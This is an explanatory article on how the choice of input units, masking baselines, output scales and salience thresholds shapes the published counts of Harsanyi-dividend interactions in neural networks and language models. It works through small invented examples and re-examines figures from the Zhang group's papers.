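# How salience thresholds and input units determine the number of interactions reported for a neural network

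## What an interaction count measures

In research on explaining neural networks, an interaction is a contribution to the network's output that appears only when certain parts of the input are present together. In a film review, for example, the words "not" and "bad" together can change a network's rating of the review in a way that neither word would alone. Since 2021, a research group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has published a series of papers reporting that, on any one input, a few dozen of the thousand or so possible interactions are enough to reproduce a trained network's output closely. The group takes these few dozen to be the network's basic patterns of inference. How much can be learned about the network from this number depends on decisions the researchers make before they count.

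### Units, masking and the output

Researchers count interactions for one trained network and one input. They divide the input into n pieces, called input units, and treat each unit as either entirely present or entirely absent. In a sentence, the units may be tokens (the word fragments that language models process), whole words, or phrases. In an image, they may be square patches or object parts such as an eye or a wheel.

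Most networks need a full-size input, so researchers cannot delete a unit. Instead they mask it by replacing it with a baseline value, which is meant to carry no information. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used the dataset average for tabular data and photographs, zero for the pixels of handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional point clouds. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, masked words in language models by replacing each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) with one fixed baseline vector.

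An input with n units, each kept or masked, has 2^n versions. The researcher runs the network on all of them and records one number, v, for each. The researcher specifies by hand what v represents, according to *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026). Most of these studies use the log odds of the correct class or of the next word, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to it. The log odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

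### Three words worked through

Write x_T for the input in which the units in the set T are kept and all others masked. The interaction effect of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of units in S, and the subsets include S itself and the empty set. For a single unit this is the output with only that unit present, minus the output with everything masked. For a pair it is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. In general I(S) is whatever remains of v(x_S) after subtracting the effects of all the smaller sets inside S.

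Take the phrase "not too bad" and a network that scores how positive a review is, in log odds. The outputs below are invented.

| Words kept | Output v | Working | Effect I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| not | −0.4 | −0.4 − 0.1 | −0.5 |
| too | 0.0 | 0.0 − 0.1 | −0.1 |
| bad | −2.0 | −2.0 − 0.1 | −2.1 |
| not, too | −0.6 | −0.6 + 0.4 − 0.0 + 0.1 | −0.1 |
| not, bad | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.4 + 2.0 + 0.1 | 3.4 |
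| too, bad | −2.3 | −2.3 − 0.0 + 2.0 + 0.1 | −0.2 |
| not, too, bad | 1.4 | 1.4 + 0.6 − 0.9 + 2.3 − 0.4 + 0.0 − 2.0 − 0.1 | 0.9 |

"Bad" alone lowers the score by 2.1. "Not" and "bad" have a joint effect of 3.4, which more than offsets this decrease, and the full phrase adds another 0.9 that no pair of words accounts for. Some papers subtract the fully masked output from every v before computing the effects. This sets the effect of the empty set to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

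The economist John Harsanyi introduced the formula in 1963, in "A Simplified Bargaining Model for the n-Person Cooperative Game". There the units are players, v is what a coalition of players can earn, and I(S) is the surplus that a coalition creates beyond what its smaller coalitions already earn. Game theorists call this surplus the Harsanyi dividend. The better-known Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition. In the example, "bad" has a Shapley value of only −0.2, which hides both its own effect of −2.1 and the share of the joint effects that nearly cancels it.

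Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied the dividend to deep neural networks (DNNs), with input units as the players and the network's output as the payoff. Later papers use "interaction concept", "interaction primitive" or "symbolic interaction" for the 2021 paper's "causal pattern" or "interactive concept", but the quantity is still I(S).

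### Exact reconstruction holds for any function

The effects of all subsets of T, including the empty set, sum to exactly v(x_T). For "too bad" the sum is 0.1 − 0.1 − 2.1 − 0.2 = −2.3, which matches the table, and the other seven rows match too. Ren, Li and colleagues prove that this holds in general and that the Harsanyi dividend is the only set of effects with this property.

The sum of I(S) over all S inside T equals v(x_T), because the terms for every smaller set cancel. For any L inside T, each set S between L and T contributes one v(x_L) term, with a plus sign if S has an even number of units beyond L and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If L is smaller than T, there are equally many plus and minus terms, so they cancel. If L is T itself, there is only one term, with a plus sign.

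This argument does not depend on the outputs coming from a neural network. If the output column held eight dice rolls, the effects would reproduce them just as exactly. The formula turns 2^n numbers into 2^n other numbers without losing information, much as one can rewrite a list of bank balances as a list of deposits and withdrawals. On a census dataset, Ren, Li and colleagues compared explanation methods by their average squared error over masked inputs. For the same five-layer network, they reported 55.6 for Shapley values and 8.5 × 10⁻¹² for the full set of dividends. The second figure is rounding error in an algebraic identity, so it would have been about as small for an untrained network.

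Li and Zhang warned that I(S) might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaningful concept behind it. They therefore looked for properties that the algebra does not guarantee. The first was sparsity, meaning that most effects should be close to zero.

### Few large effects

The empirical claim in this literature, as Ren, Li and colleagues state it, is that a set of interactions much smaller than 2^n is enough to approximate a network's output on every masked input. They put the set's size at 10 to 100 for most of their networks. Exact reconstruction is a theorem, but they call this claim a remark because it rests on observation, which could have shown it to be false.

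For some functions, the interaction effects reconstruct the output exactly but are far from sparse. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an output that depends only on whether the number of units present is odd or even. If the output v is +1 for odd and −1 for even, each unit added to an interaction doubles the size of its effect. With ten units, all 1,024 effects are non-zero, the largest has size 1,024, and 386 of them exceed a twentieth of the largest.

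Random noise in the outputs also reduces sparsity, because calculating the joint effect of ten units means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in that effect has a standard deviation of 0.32.

Ren, Gao and colleagues later derived conditions under which only a few effects can be large. Sets above a certain size must have no effect. The average output must rise as more units are present, and must not fall too quickly as units are removed. Their bound on the number of large effects is tight only when positive and negative effects do not nearly cancel. These assumptions about the network and the task may not hold for a given network.

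The order of an interaction is the number of units in it, so "not, bad" has order two. Ten units have 10 possible interactions of order one, 45 of order two and 252 of order five, and most of the 1,024 candidates have order four, five or six. The strength curve is the list of absolute effects sorted from strongest to weakest. For "not too bad", leaving out the empty set, the curve is 3.4, 2.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1.

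Ren, Gao and colleagues plotted such curves for networks trained on tables, images and point clouds, dividing each sample's effects by its strongest one and then averaging over samples. Every curve fell steeply and then stayed close to zero. This is evidence for sparsity, since a parity function would produce a very different curve. But the curves alone don't give a count, because the paper describes strengths below its cut-off as falling roughly exponentially, and such a decline has no step to separate the important interactions from the rest. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) pools the sorted effects from 100 samples and estimates that at most about 5,000 interactions, or an average of 50 per sample, have more than negligible strength.

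### Why n is usually about ten

An exact calculation for an input with n units requires running the network on all 2^n masked versions of that input. Ten units take 1,024 runs, twenty take more than a million, and twenty-five take about 33.6 million. Lou and colleagues used ten words per prompt and ran each language model 1,024 times. Fitting the effects then took another 30 to 60 seconds per sample.

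The amount of computation required therefore affects what researchers treat as a unit. A point cloud in one of the standard datasets has 2,500 points, which can be masked in 2^2,500 ways, so Li and Zhang grouped the points into 8 to 10 parts. Zhang and colleagues divided images into a grid of 25 blocks and computed interactions among only the ten most strongly activated blocks. When a separate test required them to cover the whole grid, they called 2^25 masked states intractable and merged neighbouring blocks until 13 units remained. Faster algorithms exist. Lou and colleagues cite one whose computation grows roughly as nK log n when only K interactions matter, but it is faster because it assumes the sparsity that an exact calculation would test.

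Keeping n near ten also limits how many interactions can be reported. With ten units, the formula above gives a maximum of 1,024, however complex the network is.

### What a researcher has to fix before counting

Six choices come before any count. The three-word phrase is enough to show most of them at work.

1. The units. If "too bad" is a single phrase, there are two units and only three possible interactions, with effects of −0.5, −2.4 and 4.2. With separate words there are seven.
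2. The maskable set. In longer texts researchers usually mask only some of the words and leave the others in place as a fixed background. If "too" always stays, the effect of "not, bad" rises from 3.4 to 4.3, because it absorbs the 0.9 that belonged to all three words.
3. The baseline value. A different stand-in can change every output except the one for the unmasked input, and all the effects with them. Ren, Li and colleagues state outright that sparsity depends on the baseline values as well as on the network.
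4. The output scale. Converting the eight log odds in the table into probabilities shrinks some effects much more than others. With a cut-off at 5 percent of the strongest effect, the count drops from five to four. Published scales also need checking: an appendix example in Ren, Li and colleagues defines v as a probability but lists effects near −13 for pairs of words, and four probabilities cannot combine to anything below −2.
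5. The extraction method. A researcher can apply the formula directly, or can first split the output into one part for the interactions defined here and another for OR interactions, which take effect when at least one unit of a set is present. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) follows the second course and picks the split that makes the total of all absolute effects as small as possible.
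6. The threshold. On the strength curve for "not too bad", a cut-off of 1 leaves two interactions and a cut-off of 0.3 leaves four. The usual rule, 5 percent of the strongest effect, puts the cut-off at 0.17 and leaves five.

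## Twenty to eighty interactions at 5 percent of the strongest

Li and Zhang counted interactions with the usual 5 percent rule, under which an interaction is salient if |I(S)| > 0.05 · max |I(S′)|, where the maximum is over all sets of units in the same input. They reported about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input and treated the rest as negligible. The threshold is relative, so it rises and falls with the strength of the strongest interaction.

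### The networks and the curves

Li and Zhang checked for sparsity on five datasets. The table lists the networks they trained on each dataset and the accuracies reported in their appendix. The sample numbers for the two tabular datasets come from Ren, Gao and colleagues, who reused the networks and the 5 percent rule.

| Dataset and task | Networks | Input units | Inputs analysed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
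| Tic-tac-toe: has X won? | two five-layer perceptrons | 9 squares | 500 | 100% |
| Wifi: which location? | two five-layer perceptrons | signal strengths | 500 | 97.75% |
| Handwritten digits: is it a 3? | LeNet, three ResNets, two VGGs | annotated parts | 100 | 99.99–100% |
| Celebrity faces: eyeglasses? | AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-13 | 9 parts of the face | 50 | 99.53–99.66% |
| 3D point clouds: which object? | PointNet, PointNet++ | 9 parts of a motorbike | 100 | 97.36–98.64% |

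The networks were small and had almost completely solved their tasks, and three of the five tasks have only two possible answers. The count therefore describes networks that are confident on easy inputs.

Li and Zhang divided each image and point cloud into 8 to 10 parts. The faces have nine (forehead, two eyes, nose, two cheeks, mouth, chin and hair), and so do the motorbikes. Nine parts have 511 possible interactions (ten have 1,023), so 20 to 80 interactions are about 4 to 16 percent of that total.

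The face parts do not cover the background, which still affects the output. Li and Zhang faded the background in steps from its baseline value to its original pixels and averaged each effect over all the steps. Since I(S) only adds and subtracts outputs, averaging the outputs first would give the same result. The averaging probably smooths away some irregularities that would otherwise appear as extra interactions, though Li and Zhang do not compare counts with and without it.

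Li and Zhang average their strength curves over inputs, as Ren, Gao and colleagues later did. The interaction at rank 10 may be "left eye, nose" in one image and "mouth, chin, hair" in another, so the curve shows how many effects are large but not which ones. Li and Zhang cite these averaged curves for the figure of 20 to 80 interactions.

The count from an averaged curve can differ from the average count for individual inputs. Suppose one image has 20 salient interactions and the rest at zero, while a second has 80, with those ranked 21 to 80 at 8 percent of its strongest. The average count is 50. On the averaged curve, ranks 21 to 80 are at 4 percent, below the 5 percent cut-off, so the count is 20. If the second image's interactions at those ranks were at 30 percent instead, the averaged curve would be at 15 percent there and the count would be 80. The range of 20 to 80 therefore shows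 the general level of the counts but gives little information about how much they vary between inputs.

### Three uses of the threshold in one paper

Li and Zhang's main count of twenty to eighty interactions uses the 5 percent threshold, but they changed the threshold for two of their other tests. They used both tests to check whether the salient interactions are more than an artefact of the formula.

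The first test was whether inputs of the same class share interactions. Li and Zhang listed the interactions most often salient across a class, called the top k a dictionary, and measured what share of each input's salient interactions it contained. They raised the threshold to 10 percent for this test, saying they wanted to analyse highly salient interactions. A dictionary of 30 to 100 entries covered more than 60 to 80 percent of an input's salient interactions. They repeated the test at 5 percent in the appendix, and the same coverage took 40 to 150 entries, a third to a half more. For nine units, 150 entries would be 29 percent of all possible interactions, so a dictionary chosen at random would cover about 29 percent of an input's salient interactions. The observed coverage is well above that, but "small dictionary" understates the size at the upper end.

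The second test compares two networks trained for the same task. Li and Zhang took the salient interactions of one network and measured what share of them were also salient in the other. They kept the second network's threshold at 5 percent and raised the first network's from 5 to 30 percent. These are the results for pairs of VGG image classifiers trained on the handwritten digits:

| First network's threshold | Share also salient in the second, VGG-13 pair | Share also salient in the second, VGG-16 pair |
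|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 15% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Almost every interaction carries over at a threshold of 30 percent, but about four in ten do not at 5 percent, the threshold used for the headline count. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the 5 percent figures only to 0.66 and 0.62. The design also favours agreement at higher thresholds, because Li and Zhang raised the threshold only for the first network, so a strong interaction there has to exceed only 5 percent in the second.

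The table also puts a limit on how stable the count can be. Every interaction that passes at 10 percent also passes at 5 percent, so the number of shared interactions cannot grow as the threshold rises. For the VGG-13 pair, 0.77 times the count at 10 percent can be at most 0.61 times the count at 5 percent. The count must then fall by at least a fifth, and the VGG-16 figures give the same limit. (This is approximate, because the published shares are averages over inputs.)

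Li and Zhang's random baseline gives a separate check on the size of the count. They drew two random sets of interactions, as large as the two networks' salient sets, and found that the proportion shared was usually below 0.05. The expected proportion is the size of the second set divided by the number of possible interactions, so a value below 0.05 means that fewer than 5 percent of possible interactions were salient. That is at most 25 interactions for nine input units, or 51 for ten, which agrees with the lower half of the published range.

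### How the shape of the curve moves the count

How much the count changes with the threshold depends on how fast the strength curve falls. For example, two curves can fall differently and still both give exactly 40 interactions at 5 percent. On the first, an exponential, each effect is about 7.4 percent weaker than the one before it. On the second, a power law, strength is proportional to rank^(−0.81), so it drops quickly at first and then levels off.

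| Threshold | Count, exponential curve | Count, power-law curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 31 | 17 |
| 5% | 40 | 40 |
| 1% | 61 | 290 |

With the exponential curve, the count roughly doubles as the threshold falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. With the power law it grows seventeenfold, so "a few dozen interactions" would be true only near the chosen threshold. Distinguishing the two cases would require counts at two or three thresholds.

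The evidence slightly favours the exponential curve. Ren, Gao and colleagues describe the strengths below the cut-off as falling roughly exponentially. The dictionary also grew by a third to a half, which is closer to the 29 percent rise in the exponential column than to the 135 percent rise in the power-law column, but dictionary size is only an indirect measure of the count per input.

An advantage of the relative threshold is that the count doesn't depend on the scale of a network's outputs. If one network's outputs are all twice as large as another's, every effect doubles and so does the cut-off, so the count stays the same. The disadvantage is that the cut-off depends entirely on the strongest interaction. If an input's effects have strengths 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.06, the cut-off is 0.05 and all five are salient. If the first rises to 4 and the others stay the same, the cut-off becomes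 0.2 and only two are salient, since the third effect equals the cut-off and the rule requires it to be larger. The count falls from five to two even though the network has lost no interactions and the four weaker ones contribute as much as before.

Differences of this size occur within Li and Zhang's examples. Their appendix lists the strongest effects in a small network that classifies film reviews. For "It is not too fast and not too slow", the strongest effect is 6.49, from the first "not too", so the cut-off is 0.32. For "It's just not very smart", the strongest effect has size 2.56, so the cut-off is 0.13. An effect of 0.2 in log odds multiplies the odds of a positive rating by 1.22 in either sentence, but it counts as salient only in the second.

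The lists also differ in how steeply they fall from the strongest effect. In a language model completing a sentence about diabetes, the second-strongest effect is 99 percent as large as the strongest (3.08 against 3.10). In a sentence about Isaac Newton, it is 51 percent as large (1.05 against 2.07). An averaged curve hides such differences. Inputs with one dominant interaction will tend to have lower counts simply because the threshold is a percentage of the strongest effect.

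### What the rule gives for functions that are not sparse

If the 5 percent rule gave a few dozen interactions for almost any function, the published counts would reveal little about neural networks. Two artificial functions, each with ten units, show how the rule behaves when a function has no sparse set of interactions.

The first is parity, where the output is +1 for an odd number of present units and −1 for an even number. The cut-off is 5 percent of the largest effect, or 51.2. Sets of six or more units pass it, with effects from 64 to 1,024, which gives the 386 interactions mentioned earlier (210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1). The rule discards the other 637 effects, which have sizes from 2 to 32. Hundreds of these are larger than 2, the most the output can change.

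In the second function, each of the 1,024 outputs is an independent random number. The random part of an effect grows with its order, because I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, and their variances add up in either case. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* that if each output has normally distributed noise of variance σ², the noise in I(S) has variance 2^|S| · σ². The standard deviation is therefore 2σ for a pair of units, 5.7σ for five units and 32σ for all ten.

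With purely random outputs, the strongest of the 1,023 effects will be around 40σ, which puts the 5 percent cut-off at 2σ. About 16 percent of the single-unit effects, 72 percent of the five-unit effects and 93 percent of the nine-unit effects exceed that. Across all orders, roughly 700 interactions count as salient. This estimate is not very sensitive to the assumed maximum, since 30σ would give about 780 and 50σ about 640.

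So the 5 percent rule makes dense functions look sparser than they are. It removes 62 percent of the interactions in a function where every one is non-zero and none is small compared with the output. But with nine units, as in the faces and motorbikes, it still leaves 256 salient interactions for parity and about 380 for random outputs, compared with Li and Zhang's 20 to 80. The formula and the threshold are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from something about the trained networks.

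This reassurance holds only near 5 percent. For ten units, raising the threshold to 10 percent reduces the count to 176 interactions for parity and about 470 for random outputs. At 30 percent, the count is about 100 for random outputs and 11 for parity, which is fewer than the 16 on the exponential curve above. A count at a high relative threshold is therefore not evidence of sparsity on its own.

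In the same 2024 paper, Ren, Zhang and colleagues used a different cut-off of 3 percent of the average change in output between the fully masked and the unmasked input. For parity with nine units, that change is 2, so the cut-off is 0.06 and all 511 interactions pass. The difference between 511 and 256 comes entirely from setting the cut-off relative to the change in output instead of the strongest effect.

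### Noise, untrained networks and noisy data

A trained network always gives the same output for the same masked input, so "noise" here means irregular variation in output from one masked input to the next. Some noise is likely because inputs with half their parts blanked out look unlike anything in the training data. Noise grows with the order of the interaction, so the count is very sensitive to it.

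Suppose an input with ten units has a strongest effect of 4 in log odds, so the cut-off is 0.2, and its true high-order effects are all zero. Independent noise in each output would push about 26 sets over the cut-off if its standard deviation were 0.01, and about 143 if it were 0.02. A network with only a few dozen salient interactions must therefore respond to masking very regularly, with irregularities well below 1 percent of its strongest effect. This is probably the best reason to take the low counts seriously. The same calculation is a reason to be careful with the weakest salient interactions of high order, because some of them could be noise.

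Li and Zhang measured this fragility by adding small adversarial perturbations to digit images and computing the relative sensitivity of a VGG-16 network's effects at each order. The sensitivity was 0.81 for single units, 2.45 for sets of three and 14.89 for sets of six.

Untrained networks are the closest real counterpart to random outputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, tracked interactions through training in seven networks on six datasets. At random initialisation, the networks had mostly medium-order interactions, which the paper attributes to noise in the output. The random function above has the same pattern because there are many sets of five, six or seven units, and each has a fairly large random effect. For ten units, the total strength peaks at order six. Early in training, the medium- and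 high-order interactions weakened and the low-order ones strengthened. Later, interactions of gradually higher order appeared.

The effects thus depend on what a network has learned, so they are not merely an artefact of the formula. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues plot the total strength at each order, not the number of salient interactions. Counting salient interactions at the 5 percent threshold in the same network before and after training would be a more direct control for Li and Zhang's result.

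Li and Zhang tested networks trained on corrupted data, made by randomly relabelling some of the wifi training examples or mixing random noise into the inputs. As the corruption increased, a dictionary of a given size covered fewer of each input's salient interactions, and the same interaction pushed less consistently towards one class. In a third experiment, they recoloured a bird dataset so that colour alone was enough to identify the class, and interactions among several units made up a smaller share of the total strength. All three results suggest that the salient interactions depend on the task, but none shows whether the number of salient interactions rises when a network has memorised noise.

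A network trained on a parity task would be another useful case. Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether a ten-digit binary sequence contains an odd number of ones, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences. They used it to test one of their conditions for sparsity, which limits how fast the average output may fall as units are removed. With half the units present, the average output must be at least (1/2)^p of its full value, where p is an exponent that varies between networks. Three language models had values of p around 0.9 to 1.5, and p = 1.5 guarantees at least 35 percent. The parity network had values from 9.9 to 19.7, and p = 9.9 guarantees only 0.1 percent. This network falls well outside the usual conditions, but the researchers measured only p and did not count its salient interactions.

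### How much the discarded effects can add up to

Each discarded effect is at most a twentieth of the strongest, but their sum can be large. An input with ten units has 1,024 effects. If a researcher keeps 50, the other 974 could sum to as much as 974 × 0.05 = 48.7 times the strongest effect if they were all just below the cut-off and had the same sign. Actual discarded effects are mostly smaller and partly cancel.

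The two curves from earlier show how wide the range is under milder assumptions. Both keep 40 interactions at 5 percent. On the exponential curve, the absolute values of the discarded interactions add up to 0.63 times the strongest effect, or about 5 percent of the total strength. On the power-law curve, they add up to 8.9 times the strongest effect, or 60 percent of the total. A reader can't tell from the count alone whether the retained interactions make up nearly the whole explanation or less than half of it.

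A reconstruction from only the salient effects can fail badly, as it does for parity. With all ten units present, the true output is −1, but the fully masked output plus the 386 salient effects is −5,505. The 637 discarded effects sum to 5,504, which would have cancelled the sum of the salient ones. When five or fewer units are present, none of the 386 applies, so the reconstruction stays at the fully masked output of −1 even when the true output is +1.

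A count therefore needs a fidelity figure beside it, which measures how closely the retained interactions alone reproduce the network's outputs. It also matters which outputs the figure covers, because an effect contributes only when all of its units are present. The unmasked input involves all 1,024 effects, including that of the empty set, but the average masked version involves only about 58. In the worst case above, the error on the unmasked input could reach 48.7 times the strongest effect, while the average error over all masked versions would be less than 3 times the strongest effect. The average error can therefore be low even when the reconstruction is poor for the unmasked input, which is the one the researcher wanted to explain.

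Li and Zhang approximate the output by the sum of the salient effects, but they give no error for this approximation at the 5 percent threshold. Ren, Gao and colleagues later argued that most effects below the threshold are exactly zero, in which case omitting them would change the sum little. Some of the 2026 papers measure the error directly.

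## Thirty to fifty interactions among ten chosen words

Ren, Gao and colleagues applied the 5 percent rule to three language models and found averages of about 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence. They counted only interactions among ten words chosen from each sentence. Ten words form 1,024 possible sets, so the averages are 3 to 5 percent of the total. The paper also contains a theorem meant to explain why the counts are so low.

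### Sentences, words and filters

The models were OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, both from Meta, and Aquila-7B from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The text came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset of Wikipedia paragraphs. Ren and colleagues took the first 30 words of each paragraph and kept adding words until they reached a suitable target word for the model to predict. The target could not be a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and the five positions before it could not contain a full stop, semicolon or similar mark. Everything before the target became the input.

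To save computation, they used the first 1,000 of more than 20,000 such sentences. SQuAD groups its paragraphs by article, so a random sample would have covered more topics. All six example sentences in the paper are about American football.

The ten words for each sentence came from annotations by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, and none was a stop word. Ren and colleagues masked only these ten and left the other 20 or more words in place. They suggest that researchers could instead choose the words with the largest Shapley values. That could leave out important words, because effects that cancel can give an important word a small Shapley value, as with "bad" in "not too bad".

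Ren and colleagues also discarded sentences for which the model predicted a stop word, and sentences in which the ten words together raised the log odds by less than a set minimum. The minimum was 1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B and 3 for Aquila-7B, which means multiplying the odds by about 2.7, 7.4 and 20, respectively. They do not report how many sentences remained.

The second filter probably lowers the average count. When the ten words barely affect the output, the strongest interaction tends to be weak, so the cut-off is low and small irregularities can exceed it. Suppose the outputs vary irregularly with a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives five-word effects a standard deviation of 0.057. Almost none of the 252 five-word sets would pass by chance if the strongest effect were 4 and the cut-off therefore 0.2, but about 95 would pass if the strongest effect were 1 and the cut-off 0.05.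 The researchers removed estimated noise before counting, which would shrink this difference. Even so, the three averages are not strictly comparable, because the OPT-1.3B average includes sentences that the stricter minimum for Aquila-7B would have excluded.

### The counts

For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained a five-layer perceptron on a tabular dataset about television news and counted its interactions at a 10 percent threshold. The monotonicity assumption in the table comes from their theorem. A sentence meets this assumption if the model's average output never falls as more of the ten words are present.

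| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B | Tabular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Salient interactions, mean | 28.73 | 50.53 | 30.13 | 54.42 |
| Salient interactions, standard deviation | 52.37 | 40.37 | 26.20 | 36.81 |
| Upper bound from the theorem (mean) | 197.84 | 293.20 | 184.23 | 229.11 |
| Sentences that meet the monotonicity assumption | 89.87% | 84.52% | 87.46% | – |
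| Mean count in those sentences | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 | – |
| Mean count in the other sentences | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 | – |

The tabular network has the highest average even though its threshold is twice as high. If its strength curve is exponential, a 5 percent threshold would give an average of about 71.

The standard deviations are large, and for OPT-1.3B the standard deviation is almost twice the mean. Since a count cannot be negative, a minority of OPT-1.3B's sentences must have very high counts, so "about 30 interactions" describes a typical sentence poorly. For instance, if 19 sentences in 20 had 17 salient interactions and the twentieth had 257, the mean would be 29 and the standard deviation 52. The six example sentences are consistent with this pattern. Their counts are 8 and 15 for OPT-1.3B, 22 and 20 for LLaMA-7B, and 46 and 15 for Aquila-7B, and five of the six are below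 the average for their model.

The headline averages also seem to cover only the sentences that meet the monotonicity assumption. For OPT-1.3B, the headline figure of 28.73 is lower than both the average for those sentences (29.06) and the average for the rest (42.67), but an average over all sentences would have to lie between the two. The other two models show the same pattern. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall average of about 30 for OPT-1.3B, 55 for LLaMA-7B and 35 for Aquila-7B.

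The small remaining differences, such as 29.06 against 28.73, probably arise because Ren and colleagues counted only interactions among up to nine words when they compared the counts with the bound. The theorem assumes that interactions above some order have no effect, and they set this limit at nine. This excludes only the interaction among all ten words. If both sets of figures cover the same sentences, that interaction was salient in about 33 percent of sentences for OPT-1.3B, 18 percent for LLaMA-7B and 3 percent for Aquila-7B. Excluding it has a negligible effect on the count, but its salience means that the theorem's first assumption often fails for OPT-1.3B even at the loosest possible setting.

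Sentences that break the monotonicity assumption have 47 to 119 percent more salient interactions than the others. Ren and colleagues attribute these cases to incomplete training, since text is so varied that a language model may not fully converge. Even these sentences average only 43 to 80 salient interactions out of 1,024, so a sentence can have few salient interactions without meeting the assumption.

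### What happens to the visible words

An input of 30 words has about a billion subsets (2^30), and the experiment reduces them to 1,024. It does so by combining interactions. For a set S of chosen words,

measured effect of S = Σ I(S ∪ T), summed over all subsets T of the visible words,

where I is the effect that a researcher would find if every word could be present or absent. Ren and colleagues prove this identity in an appendix. Effects that involve only some of the words in S cancel, as in the proof of exact reconstruction. Only effects that involve all of S remain, with every possible combination of visible words.

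With 20 visible words, each measured effect is the sum of 2^20 (about a million) underlying effects. Interactions that involve only visible words are not counted, because they contribute equally to every output, including the "fully masked" one.

Combining effects can raise or lower the count. For example, a researcher might mask only "Paris" and "capital" in the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and use the log odds of "France" as the output. Suppose that "the" and "of" are the only visible words that affect this output. The effects below are invented.

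| Chosen words | Alone | With "the" | With "of" | With both | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.40 |
| capital | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Paris, capital | 1.20 | 0 | −1.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

The strongest of the twelve underlying effects is 2.00 and the cut-off is 0.10, so four are salient. The cut-off for the three measured effects is 0.12, and two are salient. "Capital" now counts as salient, although none of the four effects behind it did. The pair "Paris, capital" no longer counts, although two of the effects behind it have absolute values above 1.

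Stop words can have large effects in real models too. In an example from Shen and colleagues, OPT-1.3B predicts the word "chemical" after a sentence about the human brain that ends "through electrical and". Shen and colleagues masked stop words as well, and the strongest effects they list are these:

- electrical, and: 4.82
- electrical: 3.46
- through, electrical, and: −2.37
- brain: 1.11
- brain, electrical, and: 1.08

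Ren and colleagues would have left "through" and "and" visible. The first three effects would then merge into a single effect for "electrical" of about 5.9, not counting any weaker effects that the list omits. The last effect would become part of the effect of "brain, electrical". The five listed interactions would become three, and the strongest of the five, between "electrical" and "and", would no longer appear as an interaction.

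Keeping the other words leaves the sentence's grammar intact. This makes the input closer to ordinary text than a row of masked words, so the model probably responds to it more regularly. The resulting counts correctly describe how the output depends on the ten words while the rest of the sentence stays fixed, but they don't include all the interactions in the sentence. Choosing ten different words would change both the effects and their number.

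The choice of words also affects whether the theorem applies. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) noted in an earlier version of the paper, *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*, that background regions and articles such as "the" can break the monotonicity assumption. They suggested using only task-related parts of the input as units. The high share of sentences that meet the assumption may therefore be partly due to choosing meaningful words.

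### What the theorem proves

Write ū(m) for the average output with m of the n units present, minus the output with none present. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Interactions among more than M units have no effect.
2. ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. For any smaller number of units m′, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), for some positive constant p.

The average value of p was 1.18 for OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B and 1.11 for Aquila-7B. With p = 1.18, one word out of ten must, on average, produce at least 6.6 percent of the full change in output.

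The proof begins by expressing these averages in terms of interactions. Let A(k) be the sum of all signed effects of order k. If a researcher picks five of ten words at random, any given pair is among them with probability 2/9, so pairs contribute 2/9 · A(2) to ū(5). The other orders contribute in the same way, each with its own probability.

The second assumption keeps every ū(m) at or above zero, and the third keeps it at or below m^p · ū(1). With ten words and p = 1.18, the average output with all of them present is at most about 15 times the average output with one. These limits restrict how large the sums A(k) can be. Ren and colleagues show that each sum grows roughly as n^(p+δ) · ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the sums.

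The last step goes from sums to counts. A(k) can be small because all effects of order k are small, or because large positive and negative effects cancel. To separate the two cases, Ren and colleagues define η(k) as A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. If pairs have positive effects totalling 5 and negative effects totalling −4, A(2) is 1, the absolute sum is 9 and η(2) is 1/9. With a cut-off τ, the number of salient interactions of order k is then at most

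|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|).

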